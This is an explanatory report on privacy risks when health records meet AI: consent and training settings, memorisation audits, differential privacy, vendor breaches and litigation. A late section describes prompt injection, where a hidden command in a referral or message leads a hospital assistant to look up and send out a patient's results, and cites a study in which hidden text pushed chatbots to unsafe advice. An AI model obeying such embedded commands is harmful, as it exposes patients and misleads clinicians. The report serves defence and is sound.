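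OpenAI says it "may" tell users about material changes to the notice by email or notification, but it is unclear whether it did so this time. The notice also doesn't limit the new rule to conversations held after 19 November, so the status of older ones is uncertain. If the rule does cover them, there is a precedent for objecting. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of applying a looser privacy policy to information that customers had given it under a stricter one, and the company settled. OpenAI's position is better than Gateway's, since users can turn training off and nobody has shown that it trains on older health chats. OpenAI could remove the doubt by excluding those chats in writing.

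The change may be riskier for OpenAI in Washington State. A user who wants her blood test explained hasn't asked OpenAI to train a future model, so the company would probably need her consent for that purpose. A setting she left on when it covered something else looks like poor evidence of consent. The Future of Privacy Forum argues more broadly that if regulators read such "necessity" rules narrowly, they could stop companies from training on health data that people upload, whatever the companies' policies allow.

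b.well has published a sensible test for all this. In b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions*, the company writes that before anyone connects their data they must be able to understand what the app will access, who will see it, how the app will use it and for how long, and what controls they have. OpenAI's notices answer most of these questions for the day on which a person reads them. In 2026, the answer to how OpenAI would use the data changed twice in ten months.

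### What disconnecting deletes

A user can disconnect a hospital at any time, but that removes only part of what OpenAI holds.

| What the user does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects a hospital | The synced record, within 30 days | Chats that mention the record, and memories from those chats |
| Deletes a chat | That chat | The synced record |
| Locks a chat | Nothing: locking hides it from history and search | The chat, with the same storage and training settings |
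| Turns off model improvement | Nothing, but OpenAI stops using new chats for training | Anything a model has already learned |

To remove all her health information from ChatGPT, the woman would have to disconnect her hospital, delete each chat that mentions her results and delete the memories separately. This was easier in January, when those chats were all in one place. Now a chat about holiday plans might also mention her kidneys, and she would have to remember that it did. She cannot undo any training that has already used her chats, so the model improvement setting matters most before her first conversation.

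Users also can't tell from OpenAI's current help page whether disconnecting their medical records deletes the copy that passes through b.well. In January, OpenAI said that it would. On the help page, which came later, OpenAI promises deletion from "OpenAI's systems" and does not mention b.well. The January promise may well still hold.

A court can also order the disclosure of chats that remain in an account. OpenAI, like most companies, reserves the right to disclose personal data to comply with the law. Jennifer Kamrass's former employer used a court order to get her therapy messages from Talkspace, and a lawyer could seek health chats in the same way. Health chats might reveal more than the hospital's file, because they also show what the patient feared and considered doing about it.

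### Relatives who never agreed

A medical record can include information about people other than the patient. The woman's record may note that her mother had breast cancer, that her brother is in treatment for alcohol use and that her son's father has hepatitis. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that consent rules usually assume that data concern one person, whereas a shared record can include information, sometimes genetic, about children, parents and other relatives. The record can also identify the doctors and nurses who wrote the notes.

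OpenAI also asks users for family history when they connect their records, and users can tell ChatGPT during a conversation to add a condition to the list. Doctors take family histories without asking the relatives' permission too, and this is generally accepted, but doctors have a duty of confidentiality and use the information to treat the patient. If a woman mentions her brother's alcoholism in a health chat and has left model improvement on, that information can now be used for training, and her brother can't turn the setting off himself.

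Asking every relative for consent is impractical, and it would stop patients from mentioning facts that matter to their care. OpenAI could do more by keeping all family history out of training, including what patients mention in a chat. It already treats synced records differently from conversations, so there is a precedent, though detecting a mention of a relative in a chat would be harder than excluding a file.

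Many people who want help with medical records are caring for someone else, such as a father with dementia. OpenAI says that users should connect only their own records. For another person's information, it suggests a separate account, or a separate project with its own memory and uploaded files. But OpenAI's promise not to train on records covers only those that arrive through a connected account. Chats that don't use connected data follow the user's ordinary training setting. A daughter who follows OpenAI's advice and uploads her father's discharge letter may therefore give his record less protection than her own connected records, unless she has already turned that setting off.

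## Experiments on whether a trained model reveals its patients

Epic says that researchers cannot extract patient data from Curiosity, the model it trained on hospital records. medConfidential complained that nobody had worked out how to prove the same about Foresight. Researchers test such claims with two main kinds of attack on models. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In extraction, the attacker tries to make the model produce private facts about someone.

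Learning that a person's record was in the training data can reveal as much as extracting data from the model, if that data came from a narrow group. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), an early paper on membership inference, gives the example of a model associated with one disease. Anyone who can show that a patient's record was used to train it may learn that the patient has the disease. Being in Foresight's training data reveals almost nothing, since it includes nearly everyone in England.

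### Why a correct guess may not be a leak

A tester might prompt a model with events from the records of two patients in its training data. The first is a 58-year-old woman with high blood sugar, a prescription for metformin and a referral for an eye check. The model predicts type 2 diabetes, which is correct, but a medical student would have guessed the same because doctors mostly prescribe metformin for diabetes. The second is a 36-year-old man with a sprained ankle and a tetanus injection. The model predicts schizophrenia, which he does have. Nothing in the prompt points to that diagnosis, so the model may be repeating his record, although the match could also be chance.

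To tell whether a model is recalling training records or applying general medical knowledge, a tester can run the same kind of prompt on patients whose records the developers used in training and on patients whose records they held back. If the model does equally well on both groups, it is relying on patterns that hold for patients in general.

### Two audits of models trained on coded records

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, which, like Foresight, continues a patient's history as a sequence of codes. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The attacker could only enter prompts and read the output. The tests varied how much the attacker knew about a patient, from nothing, to the patient's age, to the first 10, 20 or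 50 codes in the record.

The main test concerned diagnoses that carry stigma. The researchers removed from the prompt any code directly related to the condition, generated many possible futures for each patient, and flagged a patient if more than 30% of those futures included the condition.

| What the attacker knew | Flagged for infectious disease (share correct) | Flagged for substance abuse (share correct) | Flagged for mental illness (share correct) |
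|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 (35%) | 49 (47%) | 8 (89%) |
| First 20 codes | 8 (44%) | 41 (59%) | 11 (73%) |
| First 50 codes | 23 (41%) | 162 (58%) | 202 (72%) |

Even with 50 codes, the model found only 11% of the patients who had one of the mental illnesses and 2% of those with an infectious disease. Someone who knows only a stranger's age would learn nothing from the model. An attacker who has 50 of a person's codes has already seen much of the record.

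Tonekaboni and colleagues reported no comparison with unseen patients for this test, so the table mixes memorized patient details with ordinary medical inference. In one flagged case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is reasonable. In another, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls whom the emergency department soon sent home, and 31% of the generated futures included alcohol abuse. The team counted this as a failure because they saw no relevant clue, but the case is less clear, since doctors also think of alcohol when a middle-aged patient keeps falling.

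They tried to settle such cases by changing the patient's age in the prompt. If a prediction disappears after a small change, the model has probably tied it to one person. In the two cases they describe in detail, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. A membership test on 10,000 samples also found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference between patients in the training data and others.

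The team tested two groups of patients it expected to be more exposed. The first was patients with a code that appears only once in the training data. For this group, the model gave worrying predictions for two codes, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, but these codes already name a sensitive condition, so an attacker who enters them has little left to learn. The second was people over 85, about 5% of the collection. The model's predictions for them were close to chance, and it flagged nobody.

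A year later, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, included unseen patients in every test. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 patients from the same Boston collection and ran three attacks.

The first experiment compared 3,000 training patients with 3,000 unseen ones. The model received up to 400 events from each record and predicted the next 100. Its predictions improved with more context, but they were never more than about 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for unseen ones.

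The second attack was designed to extract a diagnosis of depression. For 300 training patients and 300 unseen patients with the diagnosis, the attacker knew just enough of the start of each record to distinguish it from every other record in the training data. The model then generated 20 continuations for each patient. At the point in training when the model performed best, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for unseen ones. For matched patients without depression, it appeared in 11.0% and 12.0%, respectively. An attacker who trusted the output would wrongly conclude that many people had depression, and would be no more accurate for training patients than for unseen ones.

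In the third attack, Stibbe and colleagues trained a second copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Nothing about a patient's health could predict the label, so the model could only get it right by memorising it. Testers call such a planted secret a canary. The researchers measured how often the model correctly ranked a patient with one label against a patient with the other, where guessing gives 50%. On training patients it scored 51.2% early in training and 54.9% at its best, while on unseen patients it stayed at 50%. A copy that they deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored 100%, so the test can detect heavy memorisation.

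An average of 54.9% could still include a few patients whose labels the model had memorised perfectly, so the researchers checked for them. The result was about as reassuring as this kind of test allows. Of the 228,508 training patients, the model assigned more than 75% confidence to the correct label for only one, and to the wrong label for one other.

Neither study is evidence about a particular model in use. Both used records from one hospital and left out doctors' notes. Stibbe and colleagues tested for only one diagnosis, and in about a third of the patients who had it, it first appeared in the record after the point where their continuations could end. They also didn't compare groups of patients. Size matters too, but it is hard to know whether it makes Foresight more or less likely to memorise patients. Stibbe and colleagues' model was trained on about 290 million events, or six per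 parameter, while Foresight was trained on about 40 per parameter, which leaves less room to memorise any one patient. But Foresight has five times as many parameters, and larger models generally memorise more. Only tests on Foresight and Curiosity themselves would show whether those models reveal their patients.

### The patients that averages hide

Attackers can do better at membership inference if they first train their own models for comparison. Suppose an attacker has a woman's chest X-ray and wants to know whether a hospital's model was trained on it. The attacker trains several models on similar data, some with her X-ray and some without. The models trained on it are about 97% confident in their diagnosis of her X-ray, while the others are about 85% confident. The hospital's model is 96% confident, so her X-ray was probably in its training data.

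In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attacker could tell whether each patient's records had been used to train a model. For each of seven collections of scans, heart tracings and health records, they trained 200 diagnostic models on random halves of the patients. On average the attack was hardly better than guessing, but for a small group of patients it succeeded almost every time. In a collection of skin photographs, the attack was nearly perfect for none of the patients with the smallest model, but for one in ten with the most powerful.

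The most exposed patients tend to be unlike the rest. In the emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared among the most exposed 1% more than twice as often as expected from their share of all patients. Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected and cancer patients 18% more often. A plausible reason is that a model trained on thousands of similar patients depends little on any one of them, while an unusual patient may be its only example of that kind.

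This is consistent with the weak results of the two audits. The audits used only prompts to attack models that generate histories, whereas Knolle and colleagues used many comparison models to attack diagnostic models. TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the university's account of the study, lists three things an attacker needs: access to the model, the patient's data point, and computers running similar models. The data point is the hardest to get, although for some patients age, sex, the reason for the visit and vital signs were enough. The comparison models are easier to get. The team used a single public one to attack two open-source X-ray models and scored 61% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The patients inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals, which may have made the attack easier.

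The average is therefore a poor way to score leakage. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes the usual alternative, counting how many people an attacker can identify with very few false positives. It links this measure to the European legal question of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they reveal about their training data. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained two alternative final stages on top of an existing X-ray model, one simple and one more complex. Accuracy was almost identical, with the simple version slightly ahead. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the attack identified 12.4% of the training records used for the complex version and 2.9% of those used for the simple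 one. It could pick out 59.6% of patients with high reliability from the complex version, but only 1.4% from the simple one. A developer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference, even though choosing the safer version would not have reduced accuracy.

### Models trained on doctors' notes

Extraction works much better on free text than on codes. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained language models further on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals to help with diagnosis. The models got better at this, but they also regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information from the records. Legally protected details include dates as well as names, so not every piece would identify someone. The team also read 200 outputs by hand and found other potentially sensitive material in 98 of them, such as stigmatised diagnoses,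 treatments and family relationships.

Unlike most codes, a sentence in a note may appear in only one patient's record. Developers often delete repeated passages from the training text to reduce memorisation, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that models also piece together a passage from near-copies. A near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact repeat. Hospital notes contain many near-copies because doctors often paste in the previous day's note and edit it.

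Talkspace's therapy messages are far more like these notes than like the codes Foresight was trained on. The reassuring results of the two audits are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot trained on therapy messages would not reveal its patients.

### When a patient meets a model trained on their own records

Memorisation can also harm patients without any attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when a doctor uses a model on a patient whose old records helped train it. Suppose the training data included three normal heart tracings from a woman who later returns with a heart attack. Her new tracing resembles the old ones because they come from the same heart, so the model may be biased towards "normal".

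The experiments used heart tracings, X-rays and emergency records to compare models trained with and without each patient's earlier data. Most predictions barely changed. Predictions differed significantly for 2.25% of later records with a random forest, a common type of model built from many decision trees, and for 0.04% with a simpler statistical model. But a few predictions shifted by more than 70 percentage points, and some effects lasted more than 25 years. Models trained on a patient's old records missed new conditions more often, and were more accurate than they should have been when the patient's condition had not changed.

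Knolle and colleagues found a modest number of extra missed diagnoses in data they had deliberately chosen to be rich in new conditions, so their experiment demonstrates the effect but doesn't measure how common it would be. However, models are commonly used on the population that supplied their training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it screens. Removing names makes the problem harder to fix, because the hospital can't tell which returning patients were in the training data and so can't have a doctor read their scans without the model.

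### Differential privacy and what it costs

The most rigorous defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person can affect the finished model. Let D be a set of patients' records and D′ the same set with one person added or removed. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some deliberate randomness, and let S be any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

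Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The guarantee is that one person's participation cannot make any outcome much more likely. ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely an outcome can become, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail, often one divided by the number of records.

When δ = 0, anything an attacker sees in the model is at most e^ε times as likely if a woman's records are in the data as if they aren't. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are, or odds of 1 to 1, can therefore reach odds of at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72 and the limit is 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73%. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the limit is 99.97%. Real attackers usually fall far short of the limit, so a model with ε = 8 may still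 be hard to attack, but the mathematical guarantee is weak.

Developers can hide individual patients by changing how the model is trained. At each update, the software limits how much any single record can change the model, then adds random noise. Both steps also make it harder for the model to learn patterns found in only a few people.

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured how much privacy protection reduces model performance, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. They trained models to detect five findings, starting some from a model already trained on everyday photographs and others from one already trained on a separate set of chest X-rays. The scores below are averages across the five collections. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is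 perfect. The second column applies the formula above to each privacy budget.

| Privacy budget (ε) | Most an attacker could be sure that one image was used, starting from 50% | Score, starting from everyday photographs | Score, starting from chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66.8 | 82.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 72.0 | 82.8 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 72.6 | 83.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 84.6 | 87.1 |

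With the better starting point, most of the loss comes from using differential privacy at all. Tightening the privacy budget from 9 to 1 lowers the score by less than one further point, so a developer who has accepted the first loss has little reason to choose a weak setting. With the worse starting point, the strictest setting lowers the score sharply, especially when there is little data. On the smallest collection, with 12,000 training images, the score fell from 88.5 to 59.4.

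The good starting model also raises a privacy problem, because it was trained on real patients' X-rays without protection. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected those patients too, with a privacy budget of about 8, the final score at ε = 1 dropped from 82.1 to 77.2.

Small groups usually bear more of the loss. In this study the group with the lowest score was mostly people aged 70 and over. At the strictest budget, their score fell by 5.9 points with the better starting model and 17.7 with the worse one. The gap between the best and worst age groups hardly widened with the better model, from 3.9 points to 4.4. That is encouraging, but the groups were broad, defined by age and sex, and the five findings appear in every collection. The study didn't test a disease with 500 patients in the country, and the way the method works suggests such patients would lose most. *Differential privacy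 for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that chest X-rays and CT scans were less affected by the noise than tissue slides, close-up skin images and recordings of disordered speech, largely because those three had smaller or more varied datasets.

Georgios Kaissis, a senior researcher on the study of exposed patients, told TUM that differential privacy makes small changes that "do not affect the model's calculations", but these measurements don't support that.

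The strength of a guarantee also depends on whether it covers each patient or each record. Researchers and companies often apply the cap to each record because that is simpler. But if a woman has ten X-rays in the data and each is protected at ε = 1, her overall guarantee is only ε = 10, and the attacker's limit rises from 73% to 99.995%. In their experiments on returning patients, Knolle and colleagues found that protecting each record at ε = 1 still left many predictions altered. Protecting each patient left at most two later records with altered predictions at any setting they tried. They did this crudely, by keeping only one record per patient, which also reduced accuracy. Better methods probably exist for large collections. A hospital buying a "differentially private" model should ask whether the guarantee covers each patient or only each record.

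### Federated learning and synthetic records

In federated learning, each hospital keeps its records and trains a copy of the model on its own computers. It sends only the changes to the model's parameters to a coordinator, which combines them with other hospitals' changes and sends back the updated model for another round. Unlike the Royal Free, these hospitals do not hand over their records.

A model trained with federated learning has still learned from every patient. Keeping the records at each hospital during training doesn't stop an attacker who can query the finished model, which is why Knolle and colleagues say that federated learning provides no protection against the attacks they studied. The coordinator also sees each hospital's changes to the model as they arrive, so a dishonest coordinator has more information to exploit than an outsider does. Federated learning lets hospitals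 train a model without moving their records, but they need to combine it with differential privacy if they also want to limit what the model reveals about patients.

The same reasoning applies to a secure data environment once someone takes a trained model out of it. The European Health Data Space will have to decide how to check such downloads. Training 200 comparison models would be a good test for a small model but would be slow for a large one. Training 200 versions of Foresight, each on half the data, would take more than a year on the equipment that trained the original. It is more realistic to require attacks that need only one or two comparison models, though they may miss some exposed patients.

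To make synthetic records, a developer trains a generator on real patients' records, has it produce artificial patients with similar patterns, and shares those instead. Synthetic records are useful for testing software and teaching students, but a generator that has memorised a patient may reproduce that patient's data in the records it produces. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks a brain scan generator for an ordinary image and receives a near-copy of a real patient's scan. It also cites research in which generators did memorise patients' images. Other researchers have adapted membership attacks to medical image generators, as in *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

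A near-copy doesn't always prove memorisation, since models sometimes produce text that happens to match a document they never saw. A developer therefore has to compare the synthetic records with both the training data and the records of unseen patients. Deleting synthetic patients who look too much like real ones helps, but it often first removes those with rare conditions, whom researchers most need. Training the generator with differential privacy guarantees a limit on what it can reveal about any one patient, but makes the synthetic records somewhat less realistic.

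### Withdrawing from a trained model

Tonekaboni and colleagues also consider patients who agreed to medical research and whose hospital years later contributed their records to a general-purpose commercial model. Some of these patients withdraw consent after the model has been trained on their records.

To remove one woman completely, the developer would have to:

1. Find her records in the training data, which is difficult if the developer has removed her name and kept no code that links back to her.
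2. Train the model again from the beginning without them.
3. Replace every copy, including versions that hospitals have adapted with their own data. If the developer let people download the model, this is impossible.

Retraining is practical for a model as small as Foresight, but for a large commercial chatbot it could take months and a lot of money, and nobody would do it for one person. A developer could instead split the patients into 20 groups in advance, train a separate model on each group and average the models' answers. If a patient withdrew, only one of the 20 models would need retraining. However, each model would be trained on far fewer patients, so it would perform worse on rare diseases.

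Approximate unlearning takes less computing than retraining the model without the woman's records. The developer briefly trains the finished model in reverse on her records, so that it becomes less likely to reproduce them, and also trains it on other records so that it doesn't get worse at everything else. It is hard to know whether this has worked. A model that no longer completes her discharge letter from its first line may still do so from a different prompt. The proper check is to compare it with a model trained without her records, but unlearning was meant to avoid training that second model. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend unlearning only "where feasible", and note that developers still lack clear criteria for when a leak requires action. It is a reasonable repair when a tester has found a model repeating a particular passage, but weak evidence that a patient's data has gone.

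Filters are an even weaker protection. A developer can block outputs that contain names or phone numbers, or train the model to refuse certain requests, but the memorised text remains in the model, and a persistent user may still extract it.

Differential privacy instead makes withdrawal matter less. If a developer has protected each patient at ε = 1, the model would have been much the same without any one patient's records, so it holds little information about her to remove. That should satisfy a patient who is worried about exposure, but not one who objects to helping a company build a product, since her records were still used to build it.

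The practical remedy for her is to be left out of the next version of the model. Developers replace their models often, and Epic trained a larger Curiosity within about a year of the first. A developer can promise to train each new model without the records of patients who have withdrawn, and to retire the old model by a stated date.

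## Breaches and attacks when AI suppliers can read the record

Someone who breaks into a supplier's database can read whole records with names attached, while someone who attacks a trained model may learn a few facts about a few unusual patients. Many AI tools need named records because a warning or draft note must be matched to the right patient, so each new supplier gives a hospital one more place from which records can leak. In the largest American health data breach, in 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, and exposed the data of about 190 million people.

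### Serviceaide's open database

Catholic Health runs six hospitals and dozens of other facilities in western New York. One of its suppliers was Serviceaide, a Californian company that sells "agentic" AI (software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) for managing IT support, according to BankInfoSecurity's *Agentic AI Tech Firm Says Health Data Leak Affects 483,000* (2025). Serviceaide kept Catholic Health's data in a searchable database that was open to the internet from 19 September to 5 November 2024.

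Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), a letter to patients, says the data may have included names, Social Security numbers, diagnoses and treatment, prescriptions, insurance details, and email addresses or usernames with their passwords. Anyone who found the database could read it without logging in. The HIPAA Journal puts the number of patients at 483,126.

Serviceaide called the exposure inadvertent, and nothing in its account suggests that an AI model caused it. It looks like an ordinary configuration mistake. Serviceaide did not explain in its notices why a company that manages IT support held prescriptions. Support requests are one plausible source, since staff who report a software fault often paste in details of the patient they were treating. A supplier that wants its AI to resolve such requests has a reason to keep them all.

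| Date | What happened | Days since Serviceaide found out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | The exposure ended | |
| 15 November 2024 | Serviceaide learned of it | 0 |
| 20 March 2025 | An outside reviewer reported whose data the database held | 125 |
| 5 May 2025 | Serviceaide posted a notice on its website | 171 |
| 9 May 2025 | Serviceaide wrote to patients and reported the breach to HHS | 175 |

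Under HIPAA, a supplier must tell the hospital about a breach within 60 days of discovering it, and the hospital must tell patients within 60 days of its own discovery, according to HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*. Even if the second period began only when the first ran out, patients should have heard by 15 March 2025, but the letters went out eight weeks later.

A supplier can warn a hospital before it has a full list of affected patients, because HHS asks it to identify them only "to the extent possible". Serviceaide's unfinished review would therefore be a weak excuse for a late warning. Serviceaide did not say in its notices when it told Catholic Health, so it is unclear which of the two was late. Either way, patients whose passwords were in the database had no reason to change them for more than seven months after the exposure began.

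Suppliers that have nothing to do with AI can also take a long time to report breaches. An intruder got into the network of Pinnacle, a consultancy, in November 2024, but Pinnacle did not tell the hospital group Providence until 30 December 2025, according to Providence's *Patient notice regarding vendor privacy event* (2026). Providence could not warn its patients before then.

Serviceaide said it had found no evidence that anyone copied the data but could not rule it out. The HIPAA Journal's *Serviceaide Pays $1.8 Million to Settle Data Breach Litigation* states that an unauthorised third party had access, which Serviceaide has not confirmed in its notices. Complete logs of who had queried the database would probably have settled the question.

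Patients filed eleven class actions. Serviceaide denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $1.8 million, or $3.73 per patient before lawyers' fees. A patient can claim up to $5,000 for documented losses or take a payment of about $50. The fund would cover 36,000 payments of $50, so payments can be that large only if more than nine in ten patients never claim. A court was due to consider the settlement in September 2026.

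### Health Gorilla: records requested under a false purpose

If a woman from Boston collapses in Ohio, the emergency doctor can ask for her records through a national exchange. The doctor's software sends her details and gives treatment as the purpose, and her own hospital's software usually sends the record back automatically. HIPAA allows this without her permission. Two sets of rules, TEFCA and Carequality, govern most of these requests, and companies such as Health Gorilla connect doctors to the exchange. Health Gorilla is supposed to check that the organisations it connects are really treating patients.

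On 13 January 2026 the record-software company Epic, three hospital groups and OCHIN, a supplier of health IT, sued Health Gorilla and several of the companies it had connected. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the companies allegedly took nearly 300,000 records by claiming to treat the patients, then used them for other purposes, such as finding clients for injury lawyers. Epic says the companies used shell companies, empty websites and fake provider numbers, and added useless documents to patients' files to make themselves look like working clinics.

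One company, RavillaMed, allegedly retrieved more than 17,000 patient records in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, while sending few back. A clinic that treats thousands of people produces notes about them, so the imbalance is a reasonable warning sign but not proof.

In March one defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted in a court filing that it had planned to provide remote care but "that did not happen". Instead, it had requested records, summarised them and passed them to law firms. GuardDog agreed to delete the data and stay off the exchanges, according to MedCity News' *Why The Epic-Health Gorilla Case Just Got Juicier* (2026). The court has since granted a permanent injunction against it.

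Days after the admission, though, GuardDog's co-owner said in a joint statement with Health Gorilla that the company's services were for treatment, which is hard to reconcile with the admission. The co-owner added that the patients had signed HIPAA authorisations. If so, GuardDog had a lawful way to get the records, since a patient can authorise a hospital to release her file to her lawyer. But the hospital would then have seen the signature and known where the file was going. GuardDog avoided both checks by stating treatment as its purpose.

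Health Gorilla denies the claims and asked the court in February to dismiss them. It says it suspended the connections as soon as it learned of the allegations, and that GuardDog described its services as treatment in 21 recorded meetings. GuardDog partly contradicts this in its filing, where it said it believed Health Gorilla knew about the law firms. Another defendant, LlamaLab, says it retrieves records for injury victims (Wicklund, 2026, *Health Gorilla Asks Court to Dismiss Epic Lawsuit*).

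Health Gorilla also accuses Epic of using the lawsuit to keep competitors away from patient data. Epic does have a commercial interest here. In a separate case, a federal judge has let a smaller company, Particle Health, pursue monopoly claims against Epic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025). These are reasons to read Epic's complaint with care, but they don't explain GuardDog's admission.

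Epic had accused another defendant, SelfRx, of taking more than 100,000 records, over a third of the total. In June Epic dropped those claims, and SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). The case against the others is still pending, and no court has decided whether Health Gorilla did anything wrong.

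The lawsuit is more about false statements than AI, but AI makes this kind of fraud more profitable. Searching 300,000 medical files for people who might sue a drug maker once took a large staff. A language model can now do it cheaply, which makes bulk records more valuable to anyone who can get them.

### How a document can give an assistant orders

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. If a hospital tells an assistant to summarise incoming letters, and a letter contains a sentence worded as a command, the model may follow that command. This is called prompt injection. The command can be in a form that a human reader would not notice, and it can arrive in a referral, a patient's message, a web page or a calendar invitation.

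No supplier has a complete fix. Developers train models to ignore such commands and use filters to catch them, which stops many attempts. But the model has no separate channel for instructions, so it must infer from wording and context who wrote them.

The damage from an injected command depends on what the assistant can do. If the assistant can only read the record of the woman with the kidney test and show her doctor a summary, a hidden command could make the summary wrong, which is dangerous, but her data would stay in the hospital. If it can send messages but can't read records, it might send spam, but it has no patient data to reveal. An assistant that can do both can be made to look up her results and send them to a stranger. It would be using its own valid login, so the access would look normal in the hospital's system.

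Besides sending email, an assistant can pass information out by opening a web address, filling in an online form or writing to a shared file. Hospitals and technology companies are adding these abilities because they are useful. For example, an assistant that reads a referral and books the appointment saves more time than one that only reads the referral.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden text could push chatbots into making unsafe recommendations. They ran 216 simulated patient conversations, covering 12 medical situations and three small commercial models, and added hidden text to half of the conversations. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations, and in 75 they still stood by it when the patient asked a follow-up question. In the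 most dangerous situations, such as recommending a drug known to cause birth defects to a pregnant woman, the attack worked 33 times out of 36. The team also tried a pregnancy case five times on each of three larger models, and the attack worked in 14 of the 15 attempts.

Those models are more than a year old and the larger ones had very few trials, so the numbers don't describe today's assistants. The test also measured bad advice rather than leaks, and none of the chatbots had access to a patient's record. It is still relevant to records because the weakness is the same whether the hidden text is written to get a bad recommendation or a copy of the file. A hospital should ask its supplier for a similar test of the product it is buying, with the permissions the product will have in use.

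### What each safeguard would have stopped

| Safeguard | Serviceaide's open database | Records requested under a false purpose | Hidden commands to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only to the fields and period needed | Far less to expose | Smaller haul per patient | Less to pass on |
| Identity checks | A login would have kept strangers out | Catches an invented clinic, but not a real company that lies | No help, since the assistant is properly logged in |
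| Logs that patients can see | Could have shown whether anyone copied data | A patient could spot a clinic she never visited | Reveals a leak afterwards |
| Encryption | Little help if the database decrypts for any visitor | None, because the requester gets a readable copy | None |
| Short retention | Fewer old records | None, because hospitals must keep records | Less old material in reach |
| Approval before sending | Not relevant | Practical for unfamiliar requesters, too slow in an emergency | Strong, if the person really looks |
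| Contract terms and audits | An outside scan would probably have found it | Only if someone checks what the requester does | Can require testing before use |

Limiting access helps in all three columns, and unlike logs and audits, it works even if nobody is checking. An IT support tool does not need prescriptions, and an assistant that books appointments does not need therapy notes. But suppliers prefer broad access because it makes their products more capable, and hospitals find it easier to grant access to the whole record than to work out which fields a tool uses.

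Encryption protects data on a stolen laptop or in an intercepted message, and a hospital does not have to notify patients if the lost data were encrypted to the official standard. But encryption doesn't protect data from a request that the system accepts as genuine.

Logs would help most against requests that state a false purpose, but American law has a gap there. Patients can ask a hospital for a list of certain disclosures of their records, and the hospital may leave out disclosures for treatment. A company that falsely claims to be treating a patient can therefore stay off the list she would use to find it. A hospital could close this gap by showing every outside request in its patient portal, with the requester's name and stated purpose. Some patients would worry about entries that turn out to be laboratories or billing offices, and someone would have to answer their calls. This still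 seems worthwhile, because only the patient knows which clinics she has visited, so nobody else can make this check.

Having a person approve each message before the AI assistant sends it is the best defence against hidden commands. OpenAI, for instance, may ask ChatGPT users to confirm before health information goes to another connected service. Approval works less well on a busy ward, because a nurse who approves 200 routine messages a day will stop reading them and could miss a leak that looks routine. The hospital can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only when the assistant writes to an address that isn't already in the patient's record.

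Contracts matter less than checks on whether companies follow them. The exchanges already had rules on permitted purposes, and GuardDog broke them for years. Epic's figures for RavillaMed suggest it would be better to compare what each company takes with what it sends back, and to question the outliers before they have taken 27,000 records.

### The stalled Security Rule

HIPAA's Security Rule sets the safeguards for electronic records but lets organisations decide how to meet some of the standards, including encryption. In January 2025 HHS proposed to make most of them compulsory. Hospitals and suppliers would have to encrypt records, make staff prove their identity in two ways when they log in, scan regularly for weaknesses and test their defences once a year. Hospitals would also need written confirmation every year that each supplier had the required technical safeguards.

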